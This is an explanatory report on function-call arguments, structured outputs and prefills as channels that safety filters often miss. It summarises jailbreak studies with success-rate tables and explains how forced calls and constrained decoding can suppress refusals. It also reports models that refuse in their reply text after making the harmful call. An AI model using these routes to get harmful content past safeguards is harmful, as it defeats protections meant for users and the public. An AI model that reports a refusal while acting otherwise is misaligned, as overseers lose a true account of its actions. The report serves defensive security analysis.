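# Structured outputs, function-call arguments and prefilled responses as weakly filtered channels

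## The fields of a model request and reply, and which ones safety filters read

Structured outputs, function-call arguments and prefilled responses are features of the programming interfaces (APIs) that software uses to call a large language model. A structured output is a reply that must follow a format the caller sets, usually in JSON, a plain-text notation for labelled data. A function call is a structured request from the model to run a named tool, and its arguments are the values the model supplies. A prefill is the opening of the model's reply, which the caller writes and the model then continues. All three exist for ordinary engineering reasons. For example, a booking program needs the date in a date field rather than somewhere in a paragraph.

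A model can put harmful text in these fields as well as in a chat reply, and safety protections may not cover them. In *The Dark Side of Function Calling*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found commercial models that mostly declined harmful requests in conversation but fulfilled them inside a function call, and a commercial safety filter that never reacted to the function calls.

### What the client sends

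An API client is whoever sends requests to the model's API. Each request is one block of structured data, and the client writes all of it. The table gives the names that OpenAI and Anthropic used for the main parts in late 2026. The OpenAI names come from its guide to structured outputs and *Function calling*, and the Anthropic names come from *Using the Messages API*, *Define tools*, *Structured outputs* and *Stop reasons and fallback*.

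| Part | OpenAI (Chat Completions) | Anthropic (Messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Request: system text | `messages`, role `system` | `system` |
| Request: user message | `messages`, role `user` | `messages`, role `user` |
| Request: function definitions | `tools`, schema under `parameters` | `tools`, schema under `input_schema` |
| Request: schema for the reply | `response_format` | `output_config.format` |
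| Request: forced call | `tool_choice`, set to `required` or to one function | `tool_choice`, set to `any` or `tool` |
| Reply: chat text | `content` | `text` block |
| Reply: function call | `tool_calls` | `tool_use` block |
| Reply: refusal signal | `refusal` | `stop_reason` with the value `refusal` |

The system text holds the developer's standing instructions on what the assistant is for, what tone it takes and what it should leave alone. It usually opens the conversation, although Anthropic now lets clients of its recent models add system messages partway through, with the same authority as the opening one. The user message is what a person types in a chat application. In a bare API request, the client writes it along with the system text.

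A function definition has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, in which the caller formally specifies the fields a call must contain and the values they may take. Anthropic recommends writing at least three or four sentences of description for each tool, and more for a complicated one. OpenAI injects function definitions into the system message, and Anthropic's API builds a system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the client's own system text. The model therefore receives whatever a client writes in a function description alongside the developer's instructions, and a filter that reads only user messages does not check it.

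The client can also attach a schema for the reply itself. Providers can enforce it by constrained decoding, which gives zero probability to every token that would break the schema. This can also block the words that would begin a refusal. OpenAI allows a reply schema to have up to 5,000 properties, nested up to ten levels deep, and up to 120,000 characters of property names and fixed values.

By default, the model decides whether to call a function. In a forced call, the client requires the model to call some function, or one particular function, instead of answering in text. Anthropic's API forces the call by writing a prefill, so the reply has to start with the call. Several of Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, return an error when a client requests a forced call, but Claude Opus 5 still accepts one.

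To write a prefill directly, a client ends the message list with an assistant message. Anthropic accepts this on Claude 4.5 and earlier models and returns an error on later ones.

The client also sends all earlier turns of the conversation with each request, including the model's past replies and the results of past function calls, because the Messages API doesn't store them by default. Anthropic tells developers that they can write the earlier assistant messages themselves. The "assistant" role therefore doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, and a filter that skips assistant messages on the assumption that it already checked them may miss text it has never seen.

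### A calendar booking, as a text-only filter sees it

Take a harmless case. One of OpenAI's examples has a model read a sentence about Alice and Bob going to a science fair on Friday and fill in a calendar event with a name, a date and a list of participants. Suppose a developer turns that event into a function, `book_event`, and adds a free-text field for notes. In Anthropic's layout, the relevant part of the reply could look like this:

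```json
{
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "I'll add that to your calendar."
    },
    {
      "type": "tool_use",
      "name": "book_event",
      "input": {
        "name": "Science fair",
        "date": "Friday",
        "participants": ["Alice", "Bob"],
        "notes": "Meet at the north entrance at 9.30. Bob brings the model bridge, Alice the poster and the spare batteries."
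      }
    }
  ],
  "stop_reason": "tool_use"
}
```

When a model replies "I'll add that to your calendar" and puts all the specifics in the function-call arguments, a filter that reads only the chat text receives only that sentence. The notes field could contain a short story or instructions for something dangerous, and the filter would still receive the same text.

Anthropic warns that when a client forces a function call, the model writes no ordinary text before the call, even if the client explicitly asks for some. A text-only filter therefore receives an empty string and has nothing to flag.

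Developers can easily build a filter that misses function-call arguments without meaning to. Anthropic's sample code for handling a finished reply loops over the parts of the reply and prints those of type `text`. This is sensible for displaying a message, but a developer who reuses the loop to feed a moderation service leaves out all the function-call arguments.

With structured outputs, by contrast, a filter on the chat text does receive the reply. When a client of OpenAI's Chat Completions interface sets a schema, the JSON object arrives in the ordinary `content` field. The object is a string of braces, field names and sentence fragments, so testing is needed to establish whether a classifier trained on conversation can classify it accurately.

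A prefill splits an answer between the request and the reply, which holds only the continuation. In Anthropic's example, a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for ant, the client writes "The answer is (" and the model returns "C". A filter on the output reads only "C" and would have to join it to the prefill to check the whole sentence.

The layout also differs between interfaces, even those of one company. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supports function calls only through the newer Responses API, which returns each call as a separate item in an `output` list instead of as a `tool_calls` entry attached to a message. Code that extracts arguments from one layout will miss them in the other.

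### Two failures: the model does not refuse, or the filter does not read

Two separate protections stand between a harmful request and a harmful reply.

Refusals come from the model's own training. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare candidate replies to the same request. Their preferences are used to train a second model that scores replies, and further training pushes the language model towards replies that score well. For a harmful request, the preferred reply is a refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists newer variants, such as direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate scoring model. All of these methods give the model a tendency to refuse harmful requests. No rule inside the model checks each field, and the tendency may be weaker in kinds of output that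 were rare in the training examples.

A guard model is a separate classifier that labels text going into or out of the main model as safe or harmful. Code takes a string from the request or the reply, passes it to the guard and acts on the label. The guard can classify only the string it receives. The vendor or the deployer decides which fields the code collects, and that decision is independent of how good the classifier is.

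Harmful text in a function-call argument can reach the caller only if the model fails to refuse and the guard fails to catch it. These failures have unrelated causes and different remedies. Training the model to refuse more reliably in arguments takes more examples of such refusals, while getting the guard to read a skipped field may take a few lines of code. A system can also have one failure without the other and show no symptom. If the model refuses reliably in its arguments, a guard that reads none of them will seem adequate until the model fails to refuse.

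OpenAI and Anthropic use the word "refusal" for different things. In OpenAI's API, the `refusal` field contains the model's own explanation, while the finish reason `content_filter` marks output that the system cut off because it contained restricted content. At Anthropic, the stop reason `refusal` comes from safety classifiers, so a researcher who counts it as the model refusing is measuring the filter. The API returns it in a normal, successful response, along with the policy category that triggered it, so code that checks only for errors will miss it. An older Anthropic page, *Handle streaming refusals*, listed the classifier's intervention as one of three ways the API handled refusals.

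Wu and colleagues offer some evidence for each failure, but their results don't fully separate the two. To test the model, they moved the attack text from a function definition to an ordinary user message. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 98% to 12% for GPT-4o, from 98% to 0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 86% to 4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Because the text was the same, its wording alone cannot explain the higher success rates with function calls. But the function-call runs also forced the model to make the call, which has no equivalent in chat, so the drop reflects the combined effect of the channel and the forcing. The Gemini API also had an active safety filter, so the filter, rather than the model, may account for some of Gemini's drop.

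The evidence on the filter is weaker. Gemini's filter stopped 34% and 30% of the harmful requests in two earlier attacks that work through ordinary prompts, but none in the function-call attack. The filter may not read function calls, or it may read them and misjudge them. The results can't distinguish between these explanations because the three attacks used different text. A better test would take passages that the filter flags in chat and place them unchanged in a function-call argument. If the filter missed them there, it could still be reading the argument badly, and it would take the provider's documentation or logs to settle the matter. All of these models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about models on sale now, but the two protections still need to be tested separately.

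### Who can write to these fields

To attack through a schema or a function definition, an attacker must be able to write one. Liu and colleagues say so in their threat model, which describes who the attacker is and what the attacker can do. The attacker is an API client or developer, not an ordinary chat user. The attacker has no access to the model's weights, hidden instructions or filters, and can send only what the public API permits: messages, function schemas, and earlier turns and tool results that the attacker wrote. Liu and colleagues treat the provider's own instructions, the model's internals and the safeguards behind the API as trusted, and everything the client submits as untrusted. They exclude applications whose developers fix the schemas on the server, where the client cannot change them.

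Most people who use a language model control only the user message. When someone types into a calendar assistant, for example, the server adds the developer's system text, function definitions and settings to every request. The user cannot force a function call or write the start of the model's reply.

End users can still influence what goes into an argument. Anyone can ask the calendar assistant to put a long text in the notes, and if the model complies, the text travels through a field that the developer's filter may not read. These users have less control than an API client because they cannot shape the field around the request, but a fixed schema does not by itself make the arguments safe. Some consumer products also let users write the function definitions. Wu and colleagues ran their attack on a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that users configure themselves, through its "actions"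 feature, which uses function calling and lets users do this.

For a provider, any field of a request could carry an attack, and the attacker may be a paying customer with a valid key. A developer with a finished application can trust the schemas because they wrote them, but has to worry about what users can cause to appear in the fields.

Harmful text in an argument is different from the harmful execution of a tool. The model doesn't run anything when it makes a function call. Google Cloud's *Function calling reference* explains that Google's models produce structured data containing a function name and suggested arguments, and external software then runs the function. OpenAI describes the exchange in five steps: the application sends a request with the available tools, receives a call, executes its own code, sends back the result and receives a final answer. The client already has any harmful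 text at the second step, even if the function does nothing or doesn't exist.

Harmful execution is the reverse case. A call that deletes every event in someone's calendar may contain no objectionable words, and its damage comes from the third step. Liu and colleagues leave such actions out because they also require tool permissions and a way past the application's safeguards. This report leaves them out too, and covers only what a model can be made to write in a field and whether a safety filter reads it.

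### Attack success rate, detection rate and the judge

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which a judge finds that the model supplied the harmful content. It measures the model, or the model together with any filters the API applies. Detection rate measures the performance of a guard, as the share of attack attempts it flags.

The 98% for GPT-4o in Wu and colleagues' test means that 49 of 50 harmful requests succeeded within five tries. With a single try, the figure was 80%. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can retry for a few cents, but it isn't comparable with single-try figures from other papers.

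The judge is usually another language model, because reading hundreds of replies by hand is slow. Wu and colleagues used a preview version of GPT-4, which was also one of the six models they attacked, and conceded that deciding automatically whether an attack has succeeded is inherently difficult: no list of criteria covers everything a harmful answer might contain. Liu and colleagues make the decision more explicit. They parse the function call, extract one target argument *r* for the harmful request *q*, and compute a harmfulness score

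H(*q*, *r*) = 20 × J(*q*, *r*),

where J is the rating from an external judge model. The attack counts as successful if H reaches a fixed threshold θ. Move θ and the success rate moves with it, although the model has behaved no differently.

Such a judge can err in both directions. It may wrongly count an argument as harmful because it opens with eager agreement, though it contains nothing usable, or because it gives confident instructions that would not work, which a language model is poorly placed to check. It may miss harmful content if the script passes it the chat text or the wrong argument. Another error is specific to function calls. In one defence, Wu and colleagues used a note instructing the model to make the call but fill the argument with an apology if the function looked harmful. This produces a valid call containing a refusal, and an evaluation that counted completed calls as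 successful attacks would count that refusal as one.

Attack success rate and detection rate together don't determine how many harmful replies get past a guard. Suppose 100 harmful requests are each tried once, the model supplies harmful content in 60 cases, and the guard flags 50 of the 100 attempts. If all 50 flags fall on harmful replies, 10 harmful replies get through. If 40 of the flags fall on attempts the model refused anyway, 50 get through. Both outcomes have the same success rate of 60% and detection rate of 50%, so the unflagged harmful replies have to be counted directly. A detection rate should also be reported with the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, because a guard that flags every function call has a detection rate of 100% but also blocks every legitimate call.

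## Function-call arguments and forced calls

### From definition to argument

OpenAI's function-calling guide gives an example of an ordinary call. The client defines a function, `get_horoscope`, with a one-line description and one required argument, `sign`. The schema makes `sign` a string, and the client describes it as an astrological sign such as Taurus or Aquarius. When a user says they are an Aquarius and asks for today's horoscope, the model can write `{"sign": "Aquarius"}`.

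The client in this example has also turned on strict mode, which OpenAI says makes the arguments adhere to the supplied schema. This constrains the form of the value but little else, so a string field can hold "Aquarius" or four paragraphs of prose. OpenAI's custom tools are even less constrained, since they take free-form text instead of fields defined by a JSON schema.

As Liu and colleagues point out, required arguments also work differently here than in ordinary programming. A Python program that leaves out a required argument stops with an error, whereas a language model fills in a value. Suppose a calendar function requires a title, a date and a time, and the user only asks for a meeting with Alice tomorrow. The model may well put 09:00, inferring the time from its whole context, which includes the function description. This is useful for bookings, but it also means that a request can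 reach the model through the function definition instead of the user message, and that the model will answer it as if filling in a form.

Wu and colleagues describe a 2023 attempt by Pelrine and colleagues to get harmful text from GPT-4 through function calls, which used three different functions and failed each time. Pelrine and colleagues looked for the text in the model's final reply, after the function had run, while Wu and colleagues looked in the function-call argument.

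Wu and colleagues propose three causes for the harmful text they found in function-call arguments. Providers may have done less safety training on arguments than on chat replies. The client can force the call, which leaves the model no ordinary way to decline. The provider's filters may also skip the arguments. Wu and colleagues rank the missing filter as a secondary cause because it lets harmful text out but doesn't make the model produce it.

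The training explanation began as an assumption, since outsiders can't inspect the training data of commercial models. It fits the observation that models tended to write short arguments by default. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because the arguments in the fine-tuning data were short. If most of those were dates, city names and account numbers, few would have contained anything for a model to refuse.

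### What a forced call takes away

All three commercial APIs that Wu and colleagues tested let the client force a function call. Gemini had only one setting for this, `ANY`, but the client could narrow the list of permitted functions. Wu and colleagues defined only one function in each request, so the providers' settings had the same effect.

A model normally refuses in a chat reply, which a forced call prevents, but it can still write an apology in a string field. Wu and colleagues' own defensive prompt works by asking for one, so their conclusion that the model cannot refuse is a little too strong. Still, an apology is an odd thing to write in a data field, and a model that learned to refuse in conversation may never have been trained to put one there.

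Forcing a call can also take away the model's chance to think first. In extended thinking mode, Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic's 2025 documentation page *Choosing a model* ruled out forced calls in that mode. Thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.1, and a forced call returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. The client can still let the model decide whether to make a call, or forbid calls. Anthropic kept this restriction for Claude Fable 5.2. *Claude Fable 5.1*, a note from LiteLLM, a company whose software translates requests between providers, gives an engineering reason: a forced call would skip the thinking. The same request had worked on Claude Fable 5.

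So a client of these newer models can ask for a particular function in the prompt, but the model can still answer in text. How much protection this adds depends on how much of the problem came from forced calls.

### The 2024 test and its two comparisons

Wu and colleagues ran the first systematic test of function-call arguments as a channel for harmful text. They used a representative set of 50 harmful requests that an earlier team had picked from AdvBench, a common benchmark with many near-duplicates. They put each request in a function definition, forced the model to call the function, and had GPT-4 judge the text returned in the argument. They tested five commercial models and one open model, Mixtral 8x7B, with up to five variants of each request.

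For three of the models, they also reported two comparisons. In one, they let the model choose whether to call the function and changed nothing else. In the other, they sent the text of the function definition as an ordinary chat message.

| Model | Forced call, one try | Forced call, up to five tries | Model chooses whether to call | Same text in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 preview) | 88% | 100% | – | – |
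| GPT-4o | 80% | 98% | 2% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 96% | 100% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90% | 98% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 86% | 32% | 4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 98% | 100% | – | – |

The function-call attack succeeded on an average of 97% of requests across the six models within five tries, and 85% on a single try. Wu and colleagues also ran three earlier attacks that disguise a request as a code-completion task in an ordinary prompt. The best of these, CodeChameleon, also had high success rates, 92% on GPT-4o and 90% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a single try, the function-call attack had a lower success rate than CodeChameleon on GPT-4o, the same rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a much higher one on Claude 3 Sonnet, where CodeChameleon succeeded on 52% of requests.

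The function-call result is interesting because the attack text was so plain. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept it simpler than in earlier attacks, as a baseline for studying the channel. The same text mostly failed in chat.

The chat comparison shows that the wording alone does not explain the missing refusals. But switching to chat removed both the function and the forced call, and it moved the client's text from the tool definitions, which providers place with the system instructions, into a user message. Any of these changes could have restored the refusals.

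Letting the model choose whether to call the function is a cleaner comparison. The definition stays where it was and the model can still write an argument, so only the setting differs. Success fell steeply on all three models, which makes forcing a large part of the explanation. But a model that is free to choose may also skip a call because it looks pointless, or ask the user what they want, so a low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognised harm. Wu and colleagues reported only the success rates, so it is unclear how many failures were refusals, how many were calls skipped for other reasons, and how many were calls with harmless arguments.

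The effect of function calling without forcing differed between models. When GPT-4o was free to choose whether to call the function, it complied with one request in 50, compared with six in chat. That difference is too small to mean much, but there is no sign that GPT-4o's function-call arguments are a weakness without forcing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 17 requests when it was free to choose and none in chat. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the numbers were 16 and two. In these two models, something about function calling weakened refusals even without forcing, and forcing weakened them much further.

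Wu and colleagues acknowledge that testing only one attack text is their study's main limitation. A model that resists this wording might comply with another, or vice versa.

Harmful text in an argument can also reappear in the chat reply that the model writes after the function has run. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues got GPT-4o to repeat the argument in that reply for 80% of the requests on one try and 96% within five. With a custom GPT, the figure was 100%. The models evidently did not reassess the harmful text before repeating it. This helps deployers slightly, because a filter on chat text then receives the harmful passage.

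### The same attack on newer models

In July 2026, Liu and colleagues ran eight existing methods, including the 2024 attack, on six commercial models. They used two benchmarks, SafeBench-Tiny with 50 harmful requests and JailbreakBench with 100. GPT-5.4-Nano rated each answer from 0 to 5, and an attack succeeded if the rating was 3 or higher. As a check, they repeated the scoring with a separate classifier from HarmBench, another safety benchmark.

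| Model | SafeBench-Tiny | JailbreakBench | JailbreakBench, HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 98% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 59% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 88% | 96% | 96% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 84% | 86% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 5% | 4% |
| Mean | 72% | 74% | 71% |

GPT-4o is the only model in both studies. Its results were 98% in 2024, then 90% and 98% in the later study. The two teams used different requests and different judges, so the close agreement is good evidence that the original result wasn't an accident of the set-up.

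Resistance to the attack varies widely among newer models, so it doesn't depend on age alone. The attack worked on 98% of requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but on 5% of JailbreakBench with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-5.4, its success rate on SafeBench-Tiny was roughly half GPT-4o's. Gemini-3-Flash is about as vulnerable as Gemini 1.5 Pro was, although a small, fast model is not the natural successor to a "Pro" one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash offered almost no resistance. On JailbreakBench, the attack needed an average of 1.23 queries per request with that model, compared with 4.91 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

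The two figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 26% and 5%, come from the same attack and the same judge. Only the requests differ, so each figure depends on the benchmark as well as the model, and neither is a general rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

If the rerun kept the forced call, as the original method prescribes, the Claude figures would mean that a model can be forced to call a function and still withhold the harmful content almost every time. Training could then counter the effect of forcing, at least against an attack text that has been public for two years.

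The function call isn't always the weakest spot in newer models. On JailbreakBench, a prompt-only attack that rewrites requests in classical Chinese had an average success rate of 85.5%, compared with 73.67% for the 2024 function-call attack. The classical Chinese attack reached 78% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the HarmBench classifier the order reverses, with 44.17% for the Chinese prompts and 70.83% for the function calls. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's inability to interpret classical Chinese. Attack rankings therefore depend on the judge, although the function-call attack gets similar scores from both.

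Wu and colleagues inferred from outside Google that Gemini's filter did not act on function calls, and the rerun adds a little support for this. Liu and colleagues also used the public APIs, so their success rates reflect both the model and any filtering its provider applied. If Google was filtering Gemini-3-Flash, the filter let through harmful arguments for at least 86% of the JailbreakBench requests. It is still unclear, as it was in 2024, whether such a filter received the arguments at all.

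### Function calls against plain conversation

Liu and colleagues also built their own attack, which spreads a harmful request across function definitions and several turns of conversation. It succeeded on at least 91% of the requests on every commercial model they tested and on both benchmarks. Their analysis of the attack's components is more useful for understanding the channel.

They ran it with function calls and again as a plain conversation, keeping the framing of the request and the examples the same. They did this with and without what they call trajectory refinement, in which later turns build on earlier failures. That gives four conditions, all tested on the 50 requests of SafeBench-Tiny.

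| Model | Conversation, no refinement | Function calls, no refinement | Conversation, with refinement | Function calls, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 82% | 76% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 50% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 22% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 88% | 0% | 98% |
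| Mean | 42% | 92% | 70% | 99.67% |

Function calls raised the mean success rate by 50 percentage points without refinement and by about 30 with it. The second increase was smaller partly because Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Flash already complied with every request in conversation, so function calls could not raise their success rates further.

Individual models varied widely around the mean. Function calling made no difference on DeepSeek-V4-Flash in either setting, because the model rarely refused in conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every request in conversation, even with up to nine queries per request, but complied with 44 of the 50 requests when function calls were used, even without refinement. With only six models tested, the evidence is limited, but the pattern suggests that the channel matters most for models with the strongest refusals in chat, as one would expect if those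 refusals don't fully carry over to function calls.

Forcing can't explain these results. Liu and colleagues describe what happened when a model turned down the request and replied in ordinary text, so the models evidently had that option. Function calling therefore had a large effect even without a forced call, and five of the six models are newer than any in the 2024 test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had low rates in the rerun because it had become good at resisting the 2024 text, or texts like it, but these results show that its function-call arguments had not become safe in general.

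The comparison doesn't isolate any one feature of the channel, because the place where the client's text appears, the required fields and the form of the answer all change together. Liu and colleagues also designed the attack for function calls and then adapted it to conversation, so the conversational version may be less convincing for reasons that have little to do with how models handle arguments. An attack written for conversation from the start might have narrowed the gap. In Liu and colleagues' human check, three annotators came within two percentage points of the automated judge's success rates, but the check covered the full attack and two other methods, not these variants.

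Still, this is the best published evidence that the channel itself has an effect. Unlike the 2024 chat comparison, it doesn't mix that effect with the effect of forcing the call.

### Client text beside the system instructions

One possible mechanism is the way the provider's software assembles the model's input. A template combines the system instructions, user messages, earlier replies and tool results into a single long text, with markers to show which part is which. Models learn in training to give the system part the most weight.

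Most commercial chat templates are hidden, so Liu and colleagues examined an open model, Qwen3.5-9B. In an ordinary chat, a harmful request arrives in the user part, and the model weighs it against higher-ranked instructions. When the client defines functions, the template puts the client's definitions and strict format rules for calls in the system part, which is reserved for the most authoritative instructions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may then treat the function rules as requirements that compete with its safety policies.

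This fits the high success rates on Qwen3.5-9B, where the 2024 attack reached 94% on SafeBench-Tiny and 99% on JailbreakBench. But one prompt-only attack reached 100% on both benchmarks with the same model, so results on a model this easy to break are weak evidence about which channel matters. The analysis also only observes where the text goes. Liu and colleagues did not move the function rules elsewhere to see whether refusals came back. That would be easy to test on an open model by keeping the function and the required argument, putting the client's description in the user part, and counting the refusals again.

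According to Liu and colleagues, the safety policies of Qwen3.5-9B lie in behaviour it learned through training. This is a further problem for the view that two sets of instructions compete side by side. A written function rule and a trained tendency to refuse are different kinds of thing, so the rule's position in the text can't by itself explain why one would outweigh the other.

The placement probably generalises to other models better than the explanation does, since OpenAI and Anthropic also put tool definitions with the system text. It isn't known how much authority their models give those definitions. A provider can train a model to trust client-written function descriptions less than the rest of the system text, wherever they appear. Liu and colleagues warn that their analysis may not describe proprietary models.

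### Refusals when a tool is merely visible

Other researchers have studied the related problem of harmful actions, where a call counts as harmful because of what it would do. Their results are relevant to why a model that refuses in chat might not refuse in a call, though they don't measure harmful prose in a function-call argument.

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) moved from chat to tool use in steps. They gave eight open models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark for tool-using models. First they asked for a plain chat answer. Then they added a system prompt that encouraged tool use but supplied no tools. Next they made the relevant tools visible but still told the model to answer in prose. Last, they told it to make the call.

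The encouraging system prompt had little consistent effect, but making tools visible lowered refusal rates on all eight models. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the requests in chat, 40% with the tools visible and 10% when told to call one. Gemma-4-12B's refusal rate fell much less, from 94% to 85% to 78%. Depending on the model, visibility accounted for between 35% and 88% of the total decline in refusals, though the system prompt in that condition still contained an instruction to emit tool calls, which contradicted the instruction to answer in prose. With that instruction removed, the range was 23% to 62%. A good part of the decline therefore occurred without the model writing any function-call arguments.

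Rodríguez and colleagues also tested whether the models failed to detect harm in tool prompts. From the models' internal activations on chat prompts, they computed a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it to the tool prompts. It still separated them well, scoring 0.76 to 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the models refused in tool use only when this internal measure of harm was very high, while in chat they also refused at lower levels. The remaining refusals in tool use were also more fragile. Among requests that Llama-3.1-70B had refused in both settings, an automated search for small changes to the prompt broke every refusal in tool use within 40 steps and none in chat.

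The training explanation would predict a model that recognises harm but acts less readily on that recognition, though finding one doesn't prove the explanation. Rodríguez and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the gap comes from pretraining, instruction tuning, safety training, tool-use training or some interaction of these. They also used a guard model to judge the chat answers but a parser to detect the calls, and they switched off the models' thinking modes where they could. Switching off thinking matters because current models increasingly think before they call a function.

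Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the gap in a way that keeps a model's general willingness to refuse out of the figure. They counted only the requests that a model had refused in chat, and computed the share of those for which it then made an unsafe call:

Δ = |{t ∈ T_R : unsafe(t)}| / |T_R|,

where T_R is the set of requests refused in chat. On five open models Δ ran from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. The low end is less reassuring than it looks. Command R made a call for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It was reluctant to use tools at all, and its 40% rate of tool use on harmless requests points the same way. The chat and tool prompts in this study shared an intent, but the tool prompts named specific tools, so part of the gap may come from the wording.

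Gupta and colleagues also tried to close the gap by adjusting an internal signal associated with refusal. The signal was weaker in tool use than in chat in four of the five models, so they set it back to its chat level. This prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call at all. The weakened signal therefore explains part of the gap, and less than half of it in most of these models.

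Commercial models can also refuse a request in their final text after making the forbidden call. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six of these models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and found that all six did this. There were still 219 runs of this kind when the system prompt stressed safety. A filter that reads only the text would miss these calls.

Counting every call as compliance, however, can overstate compliance, because a careful model may respond to a harmful request with a call that checks a record or alerts a compliance team. *Lumen-bench*, a benchmark from October 2026, therefore grades calls on four levels. Of 17,791 tool calls, it excludes 913 that only read data and 56 with no meaningful arguments. Simple rules can't sort the remaining 16,822, so at the strictest level a language model reads the request, the reply and the call together. Rodríguez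 and colleagues counted any call to the relevant function as compliance, so some of their lost refusals may have been harmless calls. Attacks that aim for text in the argument are less affected, because the judge can read the text itself.

### Models released since mid-2026

As of early October 2026, there appear to be no published results for function-call attacks on models released since mid-2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The closest results come from general jailbreak tests in August. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. The testers found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

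The last two need to be tested in function calls before we can assume they hold up there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all 50 requests in Liu and colleagues' plain conversations but complied with 44 of them in function calls without refinement.

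## How an enforced output format can remove the refusal

A model that must call a function can still write a refusal in a string field. An enforced schema can prevent this by limiting which words the model can produce at each point in the reply, so that some fields leave no room for a refusal.

### From schema to mask

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the serving software uses them to draw the next token. Constrained decoding adds a step between the scoring and the draw.

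The software first translates the caller's schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid replies. As the model writes, a parser tracks the reply's position in the grammar. After `{"date": "`, for example, the parser's state is "inside the value of the date field". The software uses this state to get a mask, which divides the vocabulary into allowed and forbidden tokens. A token is allowed if at least one valid reply begins with the text so far followed by that token. The software sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them a probability of zero. It then draws a token, updates the parser and repeats the process with a new mask. Red Hat describes this process in vLLM, an open-source system for serving models, where the mask changes as the model completes each field. Masking can take little compute because, according to *The Hitchhiker's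 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), software can work out the allowed tokens for every parser state once per schema and then look them up.

In symbols, let *y* be the text so far, P(*v* | *y*) the model's own probability for token *v*, and A(*y*) the set of tokens that the mask allows. The probability of *v* under the grammar G is

P_G(*v* | *y*) = P(*v* | *y*) / Σ_{*w* ∈ A(*y*)} P(*w* | *y*) if *v* ∈ A(*y*), and 0 otherwise.

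The denominator is the total probability of the allowed tokens, and dividing by it renormalises their probabilities so that they add up to one again. Allowed tokens keep their odds relative to each other, but a token to which the model gave a very low probability can become certain if the mask removes all the alternatives. Prompting and fine-tuning only shift probabilities, as *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out, whereas a mask removes continuations however probable they were.

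*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves that any reply that ends normally under this procedure fits the grammar. It also proves that two schemas that permit the same replies give the same masks, even if the schemas are written differently.

### A brace, a free-text field and a fixed value

The numbers in this table are invented. The first two cases concern a request the model would normally refuse. The third is a calendar function with a `status` field, where the model would otherwise decline an invitation but the schema permits only the value "confirmed".

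| Case | Next token | Model's own probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply must open with a brace | `I` (as in "I can't help") | 0.90 | 0 |
| | `Sorry` | 0.07 | 0 |
| | `Here` | 0.02 | 0 |
| | `{` | 0.01 | 1 |
| Inside a free-text field | `I` (as in "I can't help") | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| | `Sorry` | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| | `First` | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| | a raw line break | 0.10 | 0 |
| Field with one permitted value | `declined` | 0.95 | 0 |
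| | `tentative` | 0.049 | 0 |
| | `confirmed` | 0.001 | 1 |

In the first case, the mask allows only the opening brace, so the model starts a JSON object, which it would have done one time in a hundred without the mask. It can no longer refuse in the usual way, with a sentence of plain prose, but it may still be able to refuse later, in one of the fields.

The free-text field gives the model a chance to refuse. JSON doesn't allow a raw line break inside a string, so the mask removes that token and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.90. This raises the combined probability of the two refusal openings from 0.81 to 0.90. If models refuse less often in such fields than in chat, it's because training has given them different probabilities when they write JSON.

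In the third case, the model's preference no longer matters. With only one allowed token, the formula divides a number by itself and gives 1, whether the model gave "confirmed" a probability of 0.9 or one in a billion. *Decode-Time Grammars* measures the choice that the mask leaves in free bits. A fixed string has zero free bits, while unconstrained text approaches log₂|V| bits per token, where |V| is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, that is 17 bits.

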